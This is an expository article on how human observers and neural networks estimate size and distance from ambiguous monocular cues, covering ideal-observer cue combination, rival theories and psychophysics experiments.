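# How neural networks and people resolve ambiguous visual cues

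## Why a single image leaves size and distance undecided

A person with both eyes open can judge distance from several sources of information, including the small difference between what each eye sees. A single photograph lacks that difference. It records the direction from which light reached the camera but not how far the light had travelled, so many different scenes can produce the same picture. People still judge distances in photographs with little effort, and since 2014 engineers have trained deep neural networks to do the same. Both must rely on cues, which are measurable features of an image that carry information about some property of the world. For example, the size of a car's image carries information about the car's distance.

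A single cue seldom determines an object's size and distance. A small ball close by and a large ball far away can cast the same image on the eye (Battaglia, Kersten and Schrater, *How Haptic Size Sensations Improve Distance Perception*, 2011). Image size fixes only the ratio of an object's physical size to its distance, a problem called the size-distance ambiguity. People rarely notice it because they experience one ball at one distance. It becomes obvious only when the surroundings offer no other cues. In an example from *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025), a drone against an empty sky may be large and far away or small and nearby, and one picture may not contain enough information to tell which.

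### Distance from size

The geometry is that of a pinhole camera. Light from an object passes in straight lines through a small opening and lands on a sensor behind it. Let the object have height H and stand at distance Z from the opening. Let the sensor lie at distance f, the focal length, and let the image on it have height h. The rays from the object's top and bottom cross at the opening and form two triangles with the same angles, one in front and one behind. Their proportions must match, so h/f = H/Z, and therefore

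Z = fH/h.

Computer vision researchers usually state focal length in pixels, rather than the millimetres photographers use, so that f and h share a unit and the answer is in metres.

If a camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and an object's image is 36 pixels tall, the object is 720/36 = 20 times as far away as it is tall. The image could therefore show a real car 1.5 m high at a distance of 30 m or a toy car 0.15 m high at 3 m.

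To get a distance from this size relation, an observer has to know H, usually by recognising the object. Psychologists call this cue familiar size. *Size matters*, an article on how familiar size affects reaching, cites a demonstration in which a golf ball looks closer than a baseball pictured at the same size. The distance estimate is only as accurate as the assumed size. *Perceiving Humans* (2020) calculated the error for pedestrians, whose heights vary. An observer who assumes everyone is of average height will misplace a pedestrian 20 m away by about 1 m on average, and the error grows in proportion to distance. Individual errors can be much larger. An observer who mistook a child 1.1 m tall for an adult of 1.7 m would place the child at almost 31 m instead of 20 m.

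The focal length f matters just as much. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) shows that multiplying f and every distance Z by the same factor leaves each image point in the same place, because the projection depends only on the ratio f/Z. With f = 1,440 pixels, the 36-pixel car is 60 m away. Doubling a photograph's size has the same effect as doubling f, so the focal length needed to calculate distance may be missing for a picture of unknown origin.

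### Distance from contact with the ground

Most objects stand on something, and that gives an observer a second route to distance. Put the camera at height Y above level ground and point it straight ahead. The horizon then lies in the image at the camera's own height. A spot on the ground at distance Z is Y metres below that level, so it appears y pixels below the horizon, and the same triangles give y/f = Y/Z, or

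Z = fY/y.

*Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) describes KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings from around Karlsruhe, made with cameras 1.65 m above the road. With that height and a focal length of 720 pixels, an object 30 m away touches the ground 720 × 1.65/30 = 39.6 pixels below the horizon. At 10 m the distance below the horizon is 118.8 pixels, and at 60 m it is 19.8. Farther objects therefore touch the ground higher in the picture, and the position of an object's base indicates its distance whatever its size. For a human viewer, the same rule gives distance as eye height divided by the tangent of the angle between the horizon and the object's base. *The Importance of Postural Cues for Determining Eye Height* credits this rule to the psychologist Sedgwick. For eyes at 1.65 m and an object at 30 m, the angle is a little over three degrees.

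Setting the two expressions for Z equal eliminates the distance and the focal length, leaving H = Yh/y. In the worked case, H = 1.65 × 36/39.6 = 1.5 m, the height of the real car. This formula is the horizon-ratio relation. *Estimation of the Horizon in Photographed Outdoor Scenes by Human and Machine* explains in pictorial terms that the horizon line cuts every object standing on the ground at the viewer's eye height.

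Contact with the ground resolves the ambiguity only for objects that are on the ground. A toy on the road 3 m away would touch the ground 396 pixels below the horizon, compared with 39.6 pixels for the car, so a viewer could tell them apart. But if the toy stood on a thin post that held its wheels 1.485 m above the road, it would match the car in both size and vertical position. *Can People Infer Distance in a 2D Scene* (Kim and Harris, 2022) illustrates this with a drawn scene in which a plane might be an airliner or a toy, and a viewer can't tell which from its size or its height in the picture.

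The ground-contact relation depends on flat ground and on a camera whose height and tilt the observer knows, and even modest violations can cause large errors in estimated distance. Tilting the camera down by one degree moves everything in the image up by about 12.6 pixels. An observer who still expects the horizon in its old place will judge an object 30 m away to be 44 m away. With a one-degree upward tilt, the estimate is about 23 m. An object 30 m away on a platform 30 cm high would seem to be nearly 37 m away. For lamps on a ceiling, the relation reverses, and more distant ones appear lower in the image.

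| | Size relation | Ground-contact relation |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Z = fH/h | Z = fY/y |
| The observer must know | focal length, true height of the object | focal length, camera height, position of the horizon |
| The scene must have | an object of the usual size for its kind | level ground, an object resting on it |
| Typical failures | toys, children, models, unfamiliar things | slopes, platforms, flying objects, a tilted or remounted camera |

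### The other cues in a single picture

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, take a list of pictorial cues, meaning cues available in one still image, from the literature on human vision. Besides vertical position and apparent size it has six entries:

- Occlusion: a near object hides part of what lies behind it. This gives the order of the two but no distance.
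- Texture density: gravel or grass looks finer-grained farther away.
- Linear perspective: parallel lines, such as the edges of a road, converge.
- Shading: a surface is brighter where it faces the light, which mostly tells a viewer about its shape.
- Focus blur: things nearer or farther than the plane of focus are unsharp.
- Aerial perspective: over kilometres, objects lose contrast and turn bluish.

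Not all depth cues are useful in every setting. For the KITTI images, van Dijk and de Croon expected only vertical position and apparent size to matter, because the resolution is too low for texture or blur to help, and the streets are too short for aerial perspective.

Combining cues does not necessarily reveal a scene's scale. Meese, Baker and Summers (2023), in *Blurring the boundary between models and reality*, point out that a perfect scale model offers the same pictorial cues as the full-sized scene. In the formulas, dividing the camera height and every length in the scene by 76 leaves every pixel in the same place. Blur is a partial exception, because a lens focused close up keeps only a thin slice of the scene sharp. Meese and colleagues showed 108 people pairs of railway photographs, one of a real scene and one of a 1:76 model, and asked which was real. People did better than chance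 with unedited pictures. When the researchers blurred the top and bottom of the real scene to imitate a close-up, people picked the model as real more often than the real railway. People therefore use blur to judge scale, and a simple edit can mislead them.

### How a network comes to rely on a cue

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on examples paired with correct answers, rather than writing the size relation or the ground-contact relation into it. A program runs each example in this training set through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network produces good answers for the training examples. Developers then try it on a test set of examples held back from training, to check that it has not merely stored the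 answers.

A depth-estimation network takes one image and outputs a distance for every pixel. The correct distances often come from a laser scanner or depth camera that recorded the same scene. In *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call the task ill-posed because scenes of different scale can give identical images, and explain that modern networks handle this by learning statistical regularities from large amounts of data. Some networks predict metric depth, in metres, while others predict relative depth, which leaves the overall scale open. One way to train for relative depth is to subtract the logarithm of the true distance from the logarithm of the predicted distance at each pixel, and penalise only the variation of that difference across the image. Doubling every predicted distance adds the same constant to every difference, so the penalty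 doesn't change.

Networks that output distances in metres need a source of scale, and early systems got much of it from regularities in their training data. Liu and colleagues report that networks trained on indoor scenes failed on driving scenes, and vice versa, because the scenes differed in scale and the cameras were different.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. If asked whether the chair is closer than the table, it answers with a word rather than a map of distances. According to *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026), developers train such models mainly on images paired with text, which need not include any measured distances.

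A good test score doesn't reveal which cue the network uses in any of these cases. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed why with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures, one each for shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit a test set drawn from the same source as the training set equally well, however large it is.

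Location here is a proxy cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the system was meant to judge. Shape, which it was meant to judge, is the core feature. Researchers also call proxy cues shortcuts or spurious features. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study the same problem under different names and seldom cite one another. One of those names is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

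Unlike a copyright tag, an object's vertical position in a picture is real evidence about its distance when objects stand on level ground, but it is unreliable when they don't. Ordinary test pictures rarely include cases where this cue fails. Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a collection of spatial questions about images, and found that the farther object was clearly higher in the picture in 976 of 1,206 questions and clearly lower in only 129. A model could do well on such a test just by checking which object is higher in the picture.

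To find out which cue a person or network relies on, researchers build a cue conflict, an input in which two cues support different answers. With the camera from the worked example, a truck 4 m tall at 40 m has an image 72 pixels tall, and a car 1.5 m tall at 30 m has one 36 pixels tall. The rule "larger in the image means nearer" therefore gives the wrong answer, that the truck is nearer. The truck touches the road 29.7 pixels below the horizon and the car 39.6, so vertical position correctly indicates that the car is nearer. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses rendered scenes of this kind, setting size and vertical position independently of true depth. Cue conflicts can also be built with solid objects. For *Familiar size affects the perceived size and distance of real objects* (2021), Maltz, Stubbs and colleagues had a playing die made at the size of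 a Rubik's cube and a Rubik's cube at the size of a die. A viewer who relied on familiar size alone would place the giant die at little more than a quarter of its true distance.

A statistically ideal observer would give more weight to whichever cue is more reliable in the scene. The depth network that van Dijk and de Croon tested did not use the size of cars and instead estimated their distance from where they met the road. It is not yet known whether people and networks resolve conflicts between cues by similar rules, or whether someone who knows a network's rule can predict where it will fail.

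## How an ideal observer would combine cues

An ideal observer is a model that makes the statistically best use of cues and prior knowledge. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, call such models normative because the models start from a hypothesis about how an observer should combine signals. They are useful to vision science because they predict exactly how far each cue should move a judgement when two cues disagree, and how much more precise the judgement should be with both cues than with one.

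### Weighting cues by their reliability

Suppose an observer has two estimates of the distance to a parked car, 10 m based on where the car meets the road and 13 m based on its size. Over many repeated measurements, each estimate would scatter around the true distance. Assume that this scatter is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and that the two estimates' errors are independent. The standard deviation (SD) measures the width of the scatter, and about two-thirds of estimates fall within one SD of the centre. Suppose the SD is 1 m for the road cue and 2 m for the size cue.

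A plain average gives 11.5 m, with an SD of about 1.12 m. That is worse than using the first cue alone, because the second cue brings in too much error. A better observer gives the first estimate a weight w and the second a weight 1 − w, and chooses w to make the variance (the square of the SD) as small as possible. The variance of the combined estimate is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two SDs. It is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when wσ₁² = (1 − w)σ₂², so that

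w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

A cue's reliability is 1/σ², and its weight is its share of the total reliability. For the car, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6 m. Reliabilities add, so the combined reliability is 1.25 and the SD is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89 m. *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011) gives the same rule for any number of independent Gaussian cues. The combined estimate is never less precise than the best single cue, but the gain can be small. Here the second cue reduces the SD by 11 per cent, whereas one as reliable as the first would have reduced it by 29 per cent.

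Under this rule, no cue is inherently dominant. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed it to explain why vision often overrides touch when people judge an object's size or shape. Vision should dominate when its variance is much lower, and touch should dominate when the view is poor enough. The weights must therefore change with viewing conditions, so the observer needs some information about how reliable each cue currently is. An observer might learn this by noticing how stable a cue's estimates are over repeated views. Ernst and Banks also described a scheme that involves no explicit calculation. In a population of neurons that each respond most to one particular height, a clear view produces a sharp peak of activity, and a vague touch signal produces a broad one. Multiplying the two activity patterns point by point gives a new pattern whose peak lies closer to the sharper of the two, so the widths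 of the peaks determine the weights.

The independence assumption matters because different cues can share a source of error. For example, a wrong focal length stretches the estimates from size and from ground contact by the same factor. When errors are correlated in this way, agreement between cues is weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent. Landy and colleagues note that the best weights must take account of the correlation. In the car example, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors reduces the second cue's best weight to zero. An observer who kept using 0.8 and 0.2 would have an SD of about 1.06 m and would do better to ignore the car's size.

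### Adding what the observer already expects

Observers usually know something about a scene before they look. Someone who knows the street, for example, may expect cars to be about 20 m away. Bayes' rule combines this knowledge with the sensory data by multiplying the likelihood (how probable the data would be at each possible distance) by the prior (how probable each distance was beforehand). The product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior, which represents what the observer should believe after seeing the data. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, point out that weighted averaging is the special case of this scheme in which the cues are independent and the probabilities are Gaussian.

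A Gaussian prior enters the arithmetic just as another cue would. Let the prior for the car be centred on 20 m with an SD of 4 m, which gives it a reliability of 0.0625. The total reliability is then 1.3125, and the estimate becomes

(1 × 10 + 0.25 × 13 + 0.0625 × 20) / 1.3125 ≈ 11.0 m.

The prior has a weight of only 5 per cent here. If fog made both cues' SDs four times as large, the prior's weight would rise to 44 per cent and the estimate would be 14.8 m, although the cues would still indicate 10 m and 13 m.

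Unlike a cue, a prior stays the same from one look to the next, so it pulls every estimate toward the same distance, here 20 m. On average, cars nearer than 20 m will seem too far away and cars beyond 20 m will seem too near. An ideal observer accepts this bias because using the prior reduces the average squared error over all the scenes it meets, as long as the prior matches those scenes. On a street where cars park at 5 m, the same prior would make the estimates worse.

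### How touching an object can reveal its distance

The two cues to the car's distance each produced an estimate in metres. Image size by itself cannot do that, because of the size-distance ambiguity. Battaglia and colleagues make the problem manageable by taking logarithms, which turn the ratio into a difference:

log image size = log physical size − log distance.

Image size here is the angle the object covers at the eye, and the relation is very accurate for small angles. Logarithms also suit perception because errors in judging a magnitude tend to grow in proportion to it, which gives them a constant SD on a log scale. With natural logarithms, an SD of 0.05 corresponds to errors of about 5 per cent, and an SD of 0.3 to errors of a factor of about 1.35 in either direction.

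Battaglia (2010), in *Bayesian perceptual inference in linear Gaussian models*, derived the formulas for this situation. Suppose an observer is about to see a ball, and that the priors on its log size and its log distance both have an SD of 0.3. The noise in measuring the image has an SD of 0.05. The observer can estimate distance by dividing the expected size by the image size, but this estimate inherits the uncertainty about size as well as the image noise. The two variances add up to 0.3² + 0.05² = 0.0925. The prior on distance has a variance of 0.09. The weight on the image evidence is therefore

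0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0925) ≈ 0.49,

and the prior on distance supplies the rest. Sharper eyesight would hardly help. With no image noise at all, the weight would rise only to 0.50, because what the observer lacks is knowledge of the ball's size.

Suppose the observer handles the ball before it appears at its unknown distance, and touch measures log size with an SD of 0.1. Combining touch with the prior on size reduces the variance of log size from 0.09 to 0.009. The image evidence then has a variance of 0.009 + 0.0025 = 0.0115, and its weight rises to 0.09/0.1015, or about 0.89. The SD of the final estimate of log distance falls from about 0.21 to 0.10.

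Suppose the observer expects a ball 10 cm across at 2 m, but the real ball is 15 cm across at 3 m. Both balls cover the same visual angle, so without touch the observer judges the ball to be 2 m away, as it would for any other combination of size and distance that produces this image. If touch correctly registers 15 cm, the observer estimates a size of 14.4 cm, which the prior has pulled slightly toward 10 cm, and a distance of 2.76 m.

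In this example, touch helps the observer estimate distance by ruling out a competing explanation of the image. The ball could look the way it does because it is small or because it is far away, so once touch shows that it isn't small, the observer can infer that it is far away. Statisticians call this explaining away. Touch alone carries no information about distance, so if the observer never saw the ball, holding it would not change the prior estimate of its distance.

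Familiar size, like touch, can reduce uncertainty about an object's size. If recognising an object reduces the SD on its log size from 0.3 to 0.05, the weight on the image evidence rises to about 0.95, even without touch. The observer becomes more confident even when the assumed size is wrong, as it would be for Maltz and colleagues' giant die.

Combining two ambiguous cues can also resolve the ambiguity in both. Landy and colleagues give the example of a surface's relief, or how far it bulges towards the viewer. Both motion and binocular disparity (the small difference between the two eyes' images) indicate relief only if the observer knows how far away the surface is. The relief implied by a given motion grows in proportion to viewing distance, while that implied by a given disparity grows roughly with the square of the distance. Suppose the motion fits a bulge of 2 cm seen from 1 m or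 4 cm from 2 m, and the disparity fits 1 cm from 1 m or 4 cm from 2 m. Only a 4 cm bulge at 2 m fits both. An observer who averaged two separate estimates of relief would miss this, so the ideal observer works out the joint probability of relief and distance before summing over the possible distances.

### Judging whether two cues belong together

Averaging makes sense only if both cues concern the same thing. Landy and colleagues describe a surface where disparity indicates that it directly faces the viewer, but texture indicates a slant of 60 degrees. If the two cues were equally reliable, a weighted average would give a slant of 30 degrees, which neither cue supports.

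*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) extends the ideal observer to this problem, using the example of a flash of light and a burst of sound that occur together. The two may share a source, as when a person speaks, or come from separate sources. The seen and heard positions are noisy measurements of where the light and sound came from, so they should be close together if there is one source but could be far apart if there are two. The observer starts with a prior probability that there is one source, then uses Bayes' rule to update it based on how well each possibility explains the gap between the two positions.

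The observer works out the best estimate of position assuming one source and the best estimate assuming two, then averages them, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is correct. The table shows the result for a light seen straight ahead and a sound heard at various angles to one side. The SDs are 2 degrees for vision and 8 degrees for hearing. The observer expects events to occur near the centre, with an SD of 12 degrees, and considers one source and two sources equally likely beforehand.

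| Sound heard at | Probability of one source | Judged position of the sound, ignoring the light | Judged position of the sound, weighing both possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.61 | 3.5° | 1.5° |
| 10° | 0.52 | 6.9° | 3.6° |
| 20° | 0.19 | 13.8° | 11.4° |
| 30° | 0.02 | 20.8° | 20.4° |

When the sound is 5 degrees from the centre, the light reduces its judged distance from the centre by more than half. At 30 degrees, the light makes almost no difference. An observer who always assumed one source would place the 30-degree sound at 1.7 degrees, close to the light. Körding and colleagues stress that the estimate is no longer a fixed weighted sum of the two measurements, because the probability of one source depends on both. A weight measured with a small conflict therefore does not apply to a large one.

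When both cues are visual, they may well come from one object, but an assumption behind one of them is often in doubt. A circle slanted away from the viewer casts an elliptical image, and an ellipse half as high as it is wide indicates a slant of 60 degrees if the figure is a circle. To illustrate, Landy and colleagues suppose that nine out of ten ellipses in the world are circles and the rest have random proportions. When disparity indicates a slant close to the one a circle would need, the best estimate lies between the two. When disparity indicates a very different slant, the figure is probably not a circle, and the best estimate is almost equal to the slant that disparity indicates. Assumptions about size can fail in the same way. Most dice are small, but if good independent evidence shows that a die is farther away than its usual size would imply, the viewer should conclude that it is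 unusually large.

### A rival theory without reliabilities

Domini (2023), in *The case against probabilistic inference*, rejects the ideal-observer approach and argues that the visual system selects the most stable interpretation of an image, not the most probable one. His theory, Intrinsic Constraint, concerns the three-dimensional shape of surfaces, such as their relief, slant or curvature. Each cue i produces an estimate of relief kᵢz, where z is the true relief and kᵢ is the cue's strength. The estimate is usually wrong because kᵢ is usually not 1. A regular pattern of dots is a strong cue, and a blotchy plaster texture is a weak one. In this theory, a weak cue makes a surface look shallower, whereas in the ideal-observer account it makes the estimate less certain.

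The Vector Sum model is the theory's rule for combining cues. It treats the separate estimates as the sides of a right-angled triangle, or of its equivalent in more dimensions, and takes the length of the diagonal:

combined estimate = √[(k₁z)² + (k₂z)² + …].

In Domini's model, a bump with a true relief of 20 mm looks 12 mm deep from texture alone if texture has a strength of 0.6, and 9 mm deep from shading alone if shading has a strength of 0.45. With both cues, it looks √(12² + 9²) = 15 mm deep. Adding a cue can therefore only increase perceived depth, whereas a weighted average of 12 and 9 mm lies between them, whatever the weights. An observer needs no information about the cues' reliability to apply Domini's rule.

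Domini defends the rule by considering things that alter the cues without changing the shape, such as the weather or the material of the surface. If an overcast sky halved the strength of shading, the estimate from shading would fall by 50 per cent, but the combined estimate would fall by only 15 per cent, from 15 to 12.8 mm. Domini proves that the diagonal responds as strongly as possible to real changes in depth, and as weakly as possible to such disturbances, if the scale of each cue reflects how much its strength naturally varies. The theory therefore still uses some statistics of the environment to set the fixed scale of each cue, but the observer does not need to judge how reliable a cue is in the current scene.

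Two observations motivate the theory. The first is that cues give biased estimates, since the same bump looks deeper with one texture than with another. The second is that a weakly textured surface looks flatter but does not seem to fluctuate, as a noisy estimate might. The second observation is weaker support, because someone who looks at the same picture twice gets much the same information each time. Domini also asks how a brain could learn unbiased estimates when it never has access to true shapes, and conjectures that it learns instead from how cues vary together.

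Both theories predict that people can detect a smaller difference in depth with two cues than with one, a result that researchers often cite in favour of the ideal observer. An ideal observer improves because combining cues reduces noise. Domini attributes the noise to memory, since people have to remember one surface while they look at the next, and assumes that it is the same for every cue. Suppose two surfaces must look 3 mm different in depth before a person can tell them apart. If texture has a strength of 0.6 and shading 0.45, the true difference must be 3/0.6 = 5 mm for texture and 3/0.45 = 6.7 mm for shading. With both cues the strength is 0.75 and the threshold is 4 mm. Reliability weighting, applied to single-cue thresholds of 5 and 6.7 mm, also predicts 4 mm. The theories differ when the two surfaces carry different cues. An ideal observer's threshold then depends on the noise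 from both surfaces, while in Domini's model it depends only on the cues of the surface that the experimenter varies.

Adding a cue can increase perceived depth even if the observer is taking a weighted average. Landy and colleagues point out that the eye's focus and the blur in the image both indicate that a computer screen is flat. Suppose texture indicates a depth of 20 mm, focus indicates 0 mm, and the two are equally reliable. The average is 10 mm. If shading also indicates 20 mm and is just as reliable, the weight on focus falls from a half to a third and the estimate rises to 13.3 mm. An observer with a prior for flat surfaces would show a similar increase.

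This defence cannot explain why a bump looks deeper than it is unless some cue is biased, because no average of 20, 20 and 0 can exceed 20. The Vector Sum model allows overestimates whenever the combined strength exceeds one, but Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2023), in *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*, reject the idea that vision must increasingly exaggerate depth as cues accumulate. They suspect that the system works best with many cues and underestimates depth when an experimenter removes some. They also note that the theories differ more sharply over a cue that registers zero depth. In the Vector Sum model, such a cue has the same effect as an absent one, whereas an ideal observer would treat it as evidence that the surface is flat, which should reduce perceived depth.

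### What "optimal" leaves open

An optimal judgement is the best one for a given prior, model of the noise and penalty for errors. Changing any of these changes the best judgement.

An ideal observer is ideal only for the set of scenes its prior describes. Yuille and Kersten describe two ways to obtain a decision rule. A researcher can model the prior and the likelihood and then apply Bayes' rule, or can fit the decision rule directly to examples so that its average loss is low. Developers of neural networks usually fit the rule to examples, which then take the place of the prior and determine how reliable each cue appears to be. If the farther object is nearly always higher in the training pictures, an ideal observer for those pictures would also give vertical position a large weight. A network could therefore come close to the ideal for its training pictures and still fail badly on others.

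Most models assume that the noise has a constant SD and that the prior is Gaussian, because this makes the algebra easy. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to locate lights and sounds, and estimated the shapes of both the noise and the prior from the data. The best-fitting noise was lowest straight ahead and rose towards the sides before levelling off, and the best-fitting prior had a narrow central peak with broad tails.

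An observer can also be wrong about the noise. In the ball example, an observer who took the SD of touch to be 0.3 when it was really 0.1 would give the image evidence a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.89. That weight is too low for the real noise, but exactly right given the observer's belief.

The penalty for errors determines which value the observer should pick from the posterior. The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error. The most probable value is best if every error carries the same penalty, which Yuille and Kersten consider a poor assumption for distances because it treats a tiny miss like an enormous one. Errors in one direction can also be worse than errors in the other. Landy and colleagues contrast tossing a ball as close as possible to a cliff edge with walking towards the edge blindfolded. If the estimated distance to the edge is 10.6 m, with an SD of 0.89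 m, the thrower should aim for 10.6 m, but a walker who accepts a 1 per cent risk of going over should stop after about 8.5 m.

A modeller who can freely choose all three could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Domini complains that probabilistic theories explain awkward results by adding assumptions and priors after the fact. Landy and colleagues do treat apparent failures mainly as signs that the researcher has misdescribed the task, and they expect real departures from the ideal to be rare. The best protection is to measure the parts separately. Ernst and Banks estimated each cue's SD from trials with that cue alone, which fixed the predicted weights for trials with both cues and left nothing to adjust. Even this method assumes that a person's discrimination threshold measures noise in the cue, whereas Domini takes it to measure cue strength.

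## What experiments on people have found

Psychologists studied the size-distance ambiguity long before anyone tested reliability weighting. Much of the early work concerned judgements of size. These pose the same problem as judgements of distance, because an observer must know how far away an object is to work out its size from its image.

### Judging size with fewer and fewer distance cues

In *Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant*, Holway and Boring (1941) seated observers at the corner where two dark corridors met. One corridor held an adjustable disc of light 3 m away. The other held a second disc at a distance of between 3 and 37 m. The second disc always covered one degree of visual angle, so it was about 5 cm across at the nearest position and 64 cm at the farthest. The experimenter changed the size of the first disc until the observer said the two looked equally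 large. Someone who judged true size would match the farthest disc with one of 64 cm, while someone who used only visual angle would choose 5 cm at every distance.

The experimenters removed distance cues in stages and summarised the results of each stage as a slope. The slope is 1 if people judge true size and 0 if they judge visual angle.

| Viewing condition | Measured slope | Corrected slope |
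|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| One eye | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| One eye, through a 1.8 mm hole | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| One eye, through the hole and a black cloth tunnel | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Observers set the adjustable disc too large even when both discs were 3 m away. Holway and Boring therefore suspected that a fault in the apparatus had produced the slope above 1, which would otherwise mean that objects seem to grow as they recede. They corrected for this by rotating all four lines by the same small angle.

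The tunnel hid the faint reflections from the corridor's walls and floor. With it in place, two observers matched a disc 53 cm across, about 30 m away, with discs of only 15 and 17 cm. They were still not judging size by visual angle alone, perhaps because a haze of light in the tunnel gave some hint of distance.

An ideal observer with a prior on distance would behave in much the same way. As the evidence about distance becomes less reliable, the prior gains weight, and judged size depends more on the image. But the experiment could not test whether people give each cue its best weight, because it did not measure how reliable the cues were. It also had only five observers, including Holway and Boring, and they differed widely. Through the small hole, their matches for the farthest disc ranged from 19 to 42 cm.

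### Weighing sight against touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) measured the reliability of sight and touch. Four people compared the heights of ridges about 55 mm tall, which they could see in a three-dimensional display, feel between finger and thumb through two robot arms, or both. They could detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent by touch alone, and 4 per cent by sight alone when the display was clear. The experimenters then made the display less reliable by scattering its dots in depth. At the highest of four noise levels, people needed a difference of 20 per cent to detect it by sight alone.

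If people weight each sense by its reliability, these thresholds imply that vision should have a weight of about 0.82 with the clear display and 0.15 with the noisiest one. To test this, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights of a ridge differ by up to 6 mm. A ridge that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall should seem 56.9 mm tall with the clear display and 52.9 mm tall with the noisiest.

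People's judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt height about as predicted, and their thresholds when using both senses were also close to the predicted values. The noise level changed at random between trials, and each ridge was present for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second. None of the four participants noticed that sight and touch had disagreed.

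### An ambiguous ball

Sight and touch each provide an estimate of a ridge's height, so an observer can average them. Resolving the size-distance ambiguity takes more than averaging, because information about distance helps an observer judge size only if the observer knows how both affect the image. In *Within- and Cross-Modal Distance Information Disambiguate Visual Size-Change Perception*, Battaglia, Di Luca and colleagues (2010) tested whether people can use distance information this way.

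Ten people watched a ball move towards or away from them for one second while it grew or shrank, and said whether it was inflating or deflating. The ball started 35 mm across and about 450 mm away. A ball approaching at 71.5 mm per second would have to shrink by about 5.6 mm per second for its image to stay the same size. If it shrank by only 3 mm per second at that speed, its image would grow, and an observer who judged by image size alone would wrongly say it was inflating.

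The experimenters could add two cues about the ball's motion. One came from viewing the ball with both eyes instead of one, and the other from a robot arm that carried the person's fingertip along with the ball. They scored each person with a confusion ratio, which is 1 if the answers depend only on whether the image grows and 0 if they depend only on whether the ball itself grows.

With one eye and no touch, everyone's ratio was close to 1. Adding the second eye reduced confusion in all ten people, and adding only touch reduced it in seven. With both cues, nine of the ten made almost no errors of this kind. People can therefore use information about distance to correct a judgement of size, even when that information comes from another sense.

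Battaglia and colleagues attribute the errors people made without distance cues to a prior that objects stay still or move slowly, which would lead people to explain a growing image by inflation. They acknowledge that the errors might instead reflect the limited choice of answers, since people could answer only "inflating" or "deflating" and some might have preferred to say that the ball was approaching.

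People relied much more on binocular vision than on touch. If they were weighting cues by reliability, touch should have been the noisier cue. A second experiment tested this by asking the same people which of two balls moved faster, using either touch or binocular vision. The two cues were similarly noisy, and only one person had significantly less noise with vision. The balls in this experiment never changed size, so people could also judge speed from the growth of the image whenever they could see the ball. This should have made vision seem more reliable than the binocular cue alone, which makes it harder to explain why people relied so little on touch.

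### Reliable cues that people do not trust

Battaglia and colleagues explain the neglect of touch by distinguishing a cue's reliability from an observer's trust in it. Reliability depends on how noisy the cue is. Trust is how strongly the observer believes that the cue concerns the property in question. A person who pokes something with a stick or plays with a yo-yo feels one position and sees another, so people often have good reason not to combine touch and sight. The images in the two eyes, by contrast, nearly always come from the same object. The ideal observer of Körding and colleagues, which estimates whether two signals share a source, would also give less weight to a precise cue that might not belong to the object.

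The apparatus may have encouraged such doubts by holding the fingertip at the centre of the ball, which would be impossible if the ball were solid. Another explanation, which does not involve trust, is that an observer can tell whether a ball is inflating from the ratio between the growth of its image and the turning of the eyes, without estimating distance. This method might avoid some of the noise that the second experiment measured. The experiment did not vary trust separately, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

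In 2011, Battaglia and colleagues analysed a task in which touching the ball was more natural. Six people, one of them an author, used one eye to view a virtual ball. On half the trials they could also feel its size with a stylus. The ball then jumped to a new position and moved across the scene, and they tried to intercept it by placing the stylus at the right distance along a fixed line. The ball's diameter varied between 14 and 42 mm, so people could not reliably judge its distance from its image alone. Each person completed 960 trials after a day of practice.

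The researchers fitted twelve observer models to each person's responses. The models differed in their answers to four questions:

- Does the observer use the felt size at all?
- If so, does the observer know how noisy touch is?
- Does the observer know how noisy the measurement of image size is?
- Does the observer respond with the most probable distance, or with the average of a few distances drawn at random from the posterior?

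There are twelve combinations instead of sixteen because the second question does not apply to an observer who ignores touch. The researchers compared the models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

The best models for all six people included touch, so everyone used the felt size to judge distance. They also gave image size the weight that its noise warranted. But five of them treated touch as noisier than it was, and so used it too little. The sixth seemed to weight touch correctly but gave the noisiest data. The researchers suspect that this person was guessing on many trials, so the result is weak evidence that anyone used touch optimally.

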